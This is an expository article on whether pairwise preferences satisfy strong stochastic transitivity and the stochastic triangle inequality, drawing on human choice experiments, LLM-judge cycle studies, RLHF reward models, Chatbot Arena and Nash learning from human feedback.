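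For larger sets, Si tests whether the pooled probabilities lie within the region that such mixtures can produce. Si measures their distance from this region and uses resampled data to check whether chance could explain it.

Every set of three, four or five snacks passed. For the images, 0.1% of triples fell outside the region. Si used half the answers to find these triples and the other half to test them, and only one gave a significant result at the 5% level.

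Si concludes that differences in taste explain the failures better than comparison difficulty does. In both experiments, differences in taste accounted for more of the observed choices, even though they are the less flexible explanation. Among all possible sets of probabilities for five options, a mixture of tastes can explain 4.8%, while a single person with unrestricted comparison difficulty can explain 11.7%. Flexibility matters because a very flexible explanation would pass the test on almost any data, so passing isn't enough to support it.

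Another task in the snack experiment gives separate evidence that some participants clearly disagreed with one another. The same people said ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Nine always preferred fruit snacks to the bar and the bar to M&M's, while six always had the opposite order. Nobody can run this check on the images because the public data don't identify who gave each answer.

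This conclusion doesn't rule out comparison difficulty, and it has little bearing on the STI. Si's method tests for failures of SST that differences in taste can't explain. A triple that breaks the STI satisfies SST, so it passes the test and isn't in the table above. Any number of the 58% of snack triples that satisfy SST could break the STI.

The KitKat triple satisfies the STI, although its gaps of 0.34, 0.08 and 0.11 violate SST. The STI allows an end-to-end gap of up to 0.34 + 0.08 = 0.42, and the observed gap of 0.11 is 0.31 below that limit. If the answers were independent, the standard error of this margin would be 0.14, but the same 31 people answered all three questions. If each person's answers form a transitive ranking, each person contributes either 0.5 or −0.5 to the margin. The average of 0.31 then means that 25 people contributed 0.5 and six contributed −0.5, which gives a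 standard error of 0.07.

Asking everyone about every pair can therefore make the check more precise. With 31 people, though, a triple would still have to exceed the ceiling by about 0.18 for the excess to be two standard errors above zero.

### Legislative districts and shoes

Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, suggest that comparisons may also be inconsistent because people compare two items only on the features that stand out for that pair. Their example comes from an experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, who showed people pictures of American legislative districts and asked which was more compact. District A beat B in 100% of comparisons, B beat C in 67%, and A beat C in 70%.

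The gaps are 0.50, 0.17 and 0.20, so the triple breaks SST by 0.30. Even with 20 answers per pair, that would be nearly three standard errors. The triple necessarily satisfies the STI because A's gap over B is already the largest possible.

In Bower and Balzano's model, each feature has a weight, and each comparison uses only the features on which the two items differ most. With all the features, it would be the Bradley–Terry model, which satisfies the STI, but the restricted version can violate it. For example, suppose people score three pairs of shoes on material, width and price, with weights of 1.5, 0.1 and 0.1, and use only one feature per comparison.

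| Shoes | Material | Width | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| i | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| j | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| k | 0 | 2 | 0 |

Shoes i and j differ most in width, and j and k differ most in price. Both features carry little weight, so i beats j only 57% of the time, and j beats k at the same rate. But i and k differ most in material, which carries a lot of weight, so i beats k 95% of the time. That probability is 0.45 above one half, three times the 0.15 that the stochastic triangle inequality allows.

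Bower and Balzano report that their model performs well on the district data and on UT Zappos50K, a data set of shoes. The model allows violations of the STI and of SST, so its good predictions alone don't show whether people's comparisons of shoes violate either one.

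## What feedback on language models shows

Chatbot developers collect far more paired comparisons than most laboratories do. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people see a prompt with two answers and mark the better one. The developers use these judgements to train a reward model, a neural network that scores each answer, and then train the chatbot to produce high-scoring answers.

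The usual reward model is a version of Bradley–Terry. It gives answer y to prompt x the score r(x, y), and sets the probability that y beats y′ to σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)), where σ is the logistic curve. Training adjusts the network to reduce the average of

−log σ(r(x, winner) − r(x, loser))

over all the comparisons, which maximises the likelihood of the observed choices under the Bradley–Terry model. Direct preference optimization, which trains the chatbot without a separate reward model, makes the same assumption, as Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*.

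The logistic link satisfies both SST and the STI, so a reward model that uses it gives fitted probabilities that satisfy both for any three answers to a prompt, whatever the annotators chose. Its predictions are therefore not evidence that people's preferences satisfy either condition. The training data may not provide that evidence either, because a prompt with only two answers has no triple to check.

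### Fitting one score to three answers

Suppose many people compare three answers, with each pair compared equally often, and p(i,j) = p(j,k) = 0.55 while p(i,k) = 1. These probabilities violate the STI, and a population of annotators who rank the answers differently can produce them.

At the best-fitting scores, each answer's fitted win probabilities have the same sum as its observed ones. Tang, Wang and Jin (2025) derive this condition in *Is Elo Rating Reliable?* by setting the slope of the likelihood to zero. Answer i's observed probabilities sum to 0.55 + 1 = 1.55. By symmetry, the scores are x, 0 and −x, so σ(x) + σ(2x) = 1.55, which gives x = 0.858.

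| Comparison | Observed probability | Fitted probability | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| i over j | 0.55 | 0.702 | +0.152 |
| j over k | 0.55 | 0.702 | +0.152 |
| i over k | 1.00 | 0.848 | −0.152 |

The model's fitted values for all three proportions are off by 15 percentage points. It predicts clear preferences for two near-ties and a weaker preference where the comparisons were unanimous. The fitted gaps of 0.202, 0.202 and 0.348 satisfy the STI. When each pair is compared equally often, fitting the model to any triple that breaks the STI produces errors in these directions.

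Tang and colleagues prove that if every pair is compared equally often, Bradley–Terry ranks the options by their average win rates, and under SST this is the true ranking. Any triple that breaks the STI satisfies SST, so the fit still puts its three options in the right order, with i on top.

When preferences violate SST, Bradley–Terry can rank the wrong option first. In the example that Deb and colleagues use for replicable learners, the second-best option has a higher average win rate than the best one, so Bradley–Terry gives the second-best a 52% chance of beating the best.

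Unequal numbers of comparisons can make STI failures harmful too. Tang and colleagues construct five players whose win probabilities satisfy SST. Player 2 would have a 60% chance of beating player 3, but the two never play each other. In the recorded games, player 2 beats player 4 70% of the time, player 4 beats player 5 51% of the time, and player 3 beats player 5 99% of the time. Fitting Bradley–Terry to these results gives player 2 only a 71% chance of beating player 5, so the model ranks player 3 far above player 2.

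Player 2 would beat player 5 99% of the time. The gaps among players 2, 4 and 5 are 0.20, 0.01 and 0.49, which break the stochastic triangle inequality, and more games between the same pairs wouldn't correct the ranking. Player 1, who beats everyone 99% of the time, still comes first, but without player 1 the fit would rank the wrong player first.

Cycles cause a different problem, because there is no correct ranking to recover. If people prefer i to j, j to k and k to i two thirds of the time each, Bradley–Terry gives all three answers the same score. If the proportions are instead 60%, 90% and 60%, j has the highest average win rate, and the model ranks the answers j, i, k, which reverses two of the three majorities. For example, it predicts that j beats i 60% of the time, although 60% of people prefer i.

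### How much annotators agree

Agreement rates give a rough estimate of the gaps in real feedback. If two people judge a pair independently, they agree with probability 1/2 + 2Δ². Deb and colleagues cite agreement of about 73% among the people who labelled comparisons for OpenAI's InstructGPT models in 2022, which corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 0.34. *TaP* (2025), which generates preference data automatically, reports agreement close to 80% among human annotators on 300 samples, which corresponds to a root-mean-square gap of 0.39.

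If every pair had a gap of 0.34, the STI couldn't fail, because two such gaps add up to more than 0.5, the largest possible gap. But agreement would also be 73% if people were unanimous about 46% of pairs and evenly split on the rest. Many triples could then contain two near-ties, and the STI can fail in such triples.

People also sometimes change their preferences when they repeat a comparison. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), which studies how chatbots should use what they remember about a user, ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They preferred the same answer in 51 of them (68%), but in only 17 of the 29 where their original preference was slight. The researchers therefore tested their models only on pairs where one answer was "much better". This makes the data more reliable but removes many of the weak preferences that an STI check needs.

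People also score single answers inconsistently, although these inconsistencies are not preference cycles. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines PRISM and PluriHarms, two data sets in which people gave numerical scores. The median PRISM annotator gave scores at least 15 points apart on more than half of the pairs of similar prompts they rated. For PluriHarms, the figure was about a third.

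Even a very large collection of human judgements may reveal little about cycles. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) contains 1.3 million comparisons of long answers to about 300,000 questions. More than 90% come from Reddit and Stack Exchange, where one comment counts as preferred to another if it was posted later but has a higher score. These comparisons cannot form a cycle of three, because the first comment would need a higher score than the second, the second a higher score than the third, and the third a higher score than the first.

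Other data sets have several annotations for each comparison, so researchers can estimate the gaps. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) uses four of them, with about 8,000 to 40,000 examples each. One of the models it tests gives every answer a mean score and a standard deviation. If the noise is independent, this is the Thurstone model with unequal noise, which can break either SST or the STI. Checking the STI directly would also require three answers to the same prompt, with several judgements of each pair.

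None of these studies reports how often human judgements of text form cycles.

### Cycles among language-model judges

Developers often replace human annotators with a language model, which reads two answers and picks the better one. Researchers have found that cycles are much more common in these judgements than in human ones.

Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, used instructions from AlpacaEval, a benchmark that ranks chatbots by their win rate against a fixed opponent. A language model compared three chatbots' answers to each instruction, judging every pair in both orders. With GPT-4-Turbo as the judge, cycles were most common when all three chatbots were similar in quality. With GPT-3.5-Turbo, the frequency of cycles hardly depended on which chatbots were compared.

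Four other studies used different material. Jahan and colleagues tested three judges on long answers. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) used answers from UltraFeedback and HelpSteer2, two public collections of rated answers. *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* (2026) used 30 documents, each with summaries from eight systems. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) reports a rate for GPT-4o's labels on Nectar, another collection of answers.

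| Study | Judge | Rate of cycles |
|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-4-Turbo | 4.0–8.5% |
| Xu and colleagues | GPT-3.5-Turbo | 20.9–22.9% |
| Jahan and colleagues | GPT-4o | 4.7% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Llama-4 | 12.2% |
| Jahan and colleagues | Gemini-2.5 | 15.3% |
| *Pairwise or Pointwise?* | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 10.8% |
| *Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* | several models | 0.8–4.1% |
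| *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* | GPT-4o | 2.0% |

The rates aren't directly comparable, because the studies chose their answers and counted cycles in different ways. Deciding each of three preferences by coin toss would produce a cycle 25% of the time, so GPT-3.5-Turbo did only slightly better than chance. For over 96% of instructions, at least one of its three preferences changed when the answers swapped places. These judges are much weaker than current models, which may produce fewer cycles.

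*Diagnosing LLM Judge Reliability* warns that low overall rates of cycles hide problems with particular documents. For one judge and criterion, 66.7% of documents had at least one cycle. That figure alone doesn't show that cycles are concentrated in a few documents, because each document's eight summaries form 56 triples, and a 2% rate of cycles spread evenly over independent triples would also give about two thirds of documents a cycle.

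Cycles have several causes. *ELSPR* (2025) links them to answers of nearly equal quality and to conflicting criteria. Xu and colleagues found that showing GPT-4-Turbo each pair in both orders reduced cycles by 17% to 44%, compared with choosing the order at random. Some cycles remained even when none of the three preferences depended on the order. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* reports that judges that score each answer separately produce almost no cycles, but cycles are unlikely whenever preferences come from numerical scores.

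Language models can also choose consistently on other tasks. *Benchmarking the rationality of AI decision making using the transitivity axiom* (2025) tested Llama models on choices between gambles and found few violations of weak transitivity. Rankings that change but stay transitive could explain all but a few of the choices.

### Three chatbots and a tie

Xu and colleagues compared 20 chatbots using GPT-4-Turbo's judgements and found no cycles when they averaged those judgements over all instructions. They found a smaller inconsistency among three of the chatbots. GPT-4-Turbo had a win rate of 0.50 against GPT-4o and 0.72 against Claude 3 Opus, while GPT-4o had a win rate of 0.68 against Claude 3 Opus.

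These numbers violate either the STI or SST, depending on which of the two tied models is better. If GPT-4-Turbo is very slightly better than GPT-4o, the intermediate gaps are about 0.00 and 0.18 and the end-to-end gap is 0.22, which violates the STI by about 0.04. If GPT-4o is very slightly better, the intermediate gaps are about 0.00 and 0.22 and the end-to-end gap is 0.18, which violates SST by about 0.04. Rounding can't explain either violation, but sampling error might. With independent yes-or-no judgements, an STI excess of 0.04 would equal two standard errors at about 1,700 comparisons per pair.

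Xu and colleagues also ranked the 20 chatbots by their win rates against each opponent. Only 20% of the chatbots kept the same position in every ranking. Under SST, the better of two chatbots does at least as well against every opponent, so the rankings would differ only because of ties or noise. The differences between the rankings are evidence against SST, but not for or against the STI.

### A direct measurement of strong transitivity

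In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) measured SST itself. They asked seven open-weight language models to choose repeatedly between jokes, people in a traffic dilemma, American cities (picking the one with more inhabitants) and isotopes (picking the one with the longer half-life). Each task had 50 items, which form 1,225 pairs and 19,600 triples.

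For each triple, they calculated how far the end-to-end probability fell below the level SST requires, counting triples that met the requirement as zero. They then simulated choices from a statistical model in which the probability depends only on the difference between two items' average win rates. The real shortfall was larger than the simulated one for every language model and task they report, even with prompt wording and item order held fixed. The typical excess ranged from 0.0002 for Qwen 3.6 35B on cities to 0.092 for OLMo 3 7B on the traffic dilemma.

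Chawla and colleagues conclude that no single ordering with independent, identically distributed noise can explain the choices. Their test is slightly less general than this conclusion because it uses average win rates in place of the unknown utilities. They propose that each language model switches between several orderings, and fit a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. On the traffic dilemma, the effective number of orderings was 1.0 for Gemma 4 31B, 4.9 for DeepSeek-R1 14B and 2.6 for the pooled human answers.

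Each component satisfies the STI, even though the fitted model lets some choices be coin tosses, because these tosses shrink all of a component's gaps by the same factor. A mixture of components with different orderings can violate the inequality, just as comparisons pooled across annotators can.

None of these studies measures the STI. A triple that violates it can still be ranked, so it doesn't count as a cycle. It also satisfies SST, so it adds nothing to Chawla and colleagues' shortfall. Xu and colleagues' "soft" measure compares each win rate with the one Bradley–Terry predicts from the other two. An STI violation would increase this measure, but so would an SST violation or a triple that satisfies both conditions without fitting Bradley–Terry. Chawla and colleagues collected enough repeated choices to check the STI for each language model.

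### Chatbot leaderboards

Chatbot Arena ranks chatbots by the votes of users, who see two anonymous answers to their own prompt and choose one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) describes how the site fits Bradley–Terry scores to the votes and converts them to a scale like that of chess ratings. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) justifies such models on the grounds that they satisfy strong stochastic transitivity. The logistic link in Bradley–Terry also imposes the stochastic triangle inequality.

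Tang and colleagues tested the Bradley–Terry model on 1,493,621 votes about 129 chatbots. They checked whether extra information, estimated from half of the votes, improved the model's predictions for the other half. Their first test didn't reject Bradley–Terry. A second version, designed to detect cyclic patterns, rejected it with a reported p-value of 0.001, although the printed test statistic corresponds to a much smaller one. A third test, based on each chatbot's rating before the vote, also rejected it, with a p-value below 10⁻¹⁰.

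With this many votes, even small departures are detectable. Tang and colleagues also compared how well different methods predict the next vote, using a loss that is 0.693 when every prediction is 50% and lower for better predictions. The loss was 0.6607 for Elo, which updates one score per chatbot after every vote, 0.6611 for a model with several numbers per chatbot, and 0.6619 for a method that estimates all 8,256 pairs separately. Using one score per chatbot therefore predicts votes about as well as the more flexible methods.

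This suggests that any STI failures between chatbots are small on average, but it doesn't rule out large ones in particular triples. Each pair has about 180 votes on average, so the excess in a typical triple has a standard error of about 0.065 and must reach 0.13 to stand out from noise. Rejecting Bradley–Terry doesn't mean rejecting the STI either, since the link may have a different shape or the chatbots' strengths may change over time.

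The leaderboard also averages over prompts and users, so three chatbots can satisfy the STI overall while their answers to a particular prompt violate it. Some pairs of chatbots meet more often than others. Strong chatbots tend to meet other strong ones (the correlation between opponents' ratings is 0.37), so the guarantee that Bradley–Terry follows average win rates doesn't apply.

### Preference models with several numbers per answer

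Developers can avoid giving each answer a single score by training a model that reads two answers together and predicts which one people prefer. Such a model can represent cyclic preferences, but comparing every pair among 100 answers takes 4,950 evaluations, while scoring them with a reward model takes 100.

Zhang and colleagues' general preference model also needs only one evaluation per answer. In its simplest form, it gives each answer two numbers, a and b, and sets the log-odds that answer i beats answer j to

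s(i,j) = a_i b_j − b_i a_j.

This is the Bradley–Terry model if b is the same for every answer. If both numbers can vary, three answers can form a cycle. For example, if the points (a, b) for three answers lie 120 degrees apart on a circle, each answer beats the next by the same amount. Larger versions use four, six or eight numbers per answer and add up the results from each pair of numbers.

The two-number version can represent cycles, but it always satisfies the STI. Zhang and colleagues scale each answer's two numbers so that the answer lies on a circle of radius 1, which makes the log-odds that i beats j proportional to the sine of the angle from i to j. Let A be the angle from i to j and B the angle from j to k. If i beats j, j beats k and i beats k, then A and B add up to less than 180 degrees, so sin(A + B) ≤ sin A + sin B. The logistic curve is concave for positive log-odds, so the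 gaps satisfy the same inequality.

The STI can fail when each answer is represented by four numbers. The best and worst answers can differ sharply on the first two numbers, while the middle answer is close to zero on both and gets its length from the other two. Suitable values give a 57% probability that the best answer beats the middle one, 57% that the middle one beats the worst, and 98% that the best beats the worst.

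On RewardBench, a test of whether a model prefers the better of two answers, the general model scored higher than Bradley–Terry. It averaged 82.29 against 74.85 with a base model of 2 billion parameters, and 91.90 against 90.56 with 8 billion. Each of the general model's scores is the best from four sizes of that model. The two-number version reached 80.33 and 91.37, so most of the improvement in both cases doesn't depend on being able to break the STI.

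Zhang and colleagues also built data sets in which the preferred answer depends on a cycle of criteria, such as honesty over truthfulness, truthfulness over helpfulness, and helpfulness over honesty. The general model predicted all of these preferences correctly, while Bradley–Terry predicted 50% to 63% of them. A model that gives each answer a single score can get at most two thirds of a three-way cycle right. The result confirms that the general model can learn cycles, but not that cycles are common in human feedback.

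### Policies that no other policy beats

If preferences form a cycle, no single answer is best, so developers need a different goal for training. In 2023, Munos and colleagues proposed Nash learning from human feedback, which treats the problem as a game between two chatbots. A policy π is a rule that gives each possible answer a probability. Let P(π ≻ π′) be the chance that people prefer an answer drawn from π to one drawn from π′. The objective is

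max over π of the min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′).

The solution is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other policy. In a three-way cycle with equal majorities, it chooses each answer a third of the time. In the uneven cycle, where i beats j 60% of the time, j beats k 90% and k beats i 60%, it chooses i two thirds of the time and j and k a sixth of the time each. A chatbot that maximises the Bradley–Terry score would always choose j, which loses to i 60% of the time.

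In the STI example, however, the two methods agree. Answer i beats j 55% of the time and k every time, so always choosing i is the Nash policy, and i also has the highest Bradley–Terry score. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) notes that if there is no Condorcet cycle, one answer beats all the others. Preferences without a cycle can still fail to fit Bradley–Terry. An STI failure alone therefore doesn't change which answer is best, so it is a weaker reason to adopt Nash methods than a cycle is.

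Later methods approximate the Nash policy by repeatedly training a chatbot against its own previous version. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these, self-play preference optimization, on an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3. Three rounds of training with feedback from a small Bradley–Terry model raised its win rate against GPT-4-Turbo on AlpacaEval from 23% to 42%. GPT-4-Turbo also judged the comparisons.

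Replacing Bradley–Terry with the general preference model raised the win rate further, to 46%. There were 12 such comparisons, covering two training methods and two sizes of feedback model, with three rounds each. The general model gave a higher win rate in all 12, by 0.7 to 4.9 percentage points, but it also always led to longer answers, which judges tend to favour. After a correction for length, it did worse in 10 of the 12. The experiment therefore provides little evidence that dropping the single score improves the finished chatbot.

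### The case for a single score

Sun and Shen (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, argue that a reward model doesn't need accurate probabilities to choose the best of several answers. It only has to rank them correctly, and any increasing transformation of the true reward does that. They call this property order consistency and show that Bradley–Terry models have it. They compare Bradley–Terry with other ways of training reward models in more than 12,000 experimental setups, using six base models and two data sets.

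The argument works best when a developer generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning also uses the sizes of the scores. It usually includes a penalty for moving away from the original chatbot, and the best policy under that penalty multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(r/β), where r is the answer's score and β is the strength of the penalty. In the STI example, with β = 1 and equal original probabilities, the trained chatbot would correctly choose i more often than j, but the ratio would be about 2.4, compared with 1.2 if the scores matched the observed 55% preference for i over j.

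A simple model also needs less data. Tang and colleagues found that when each player had few games, Elo predicted results better than more flexible models, even if the Bradley–Terry model was wrong. With enough games per player, the flexible models could predict better. Feedback on individual answers is usually sparse. For example, Jahan and colleagues' collection has only about four comparisons per question, so a model has to learn mostly from similarities between different questions and answers.
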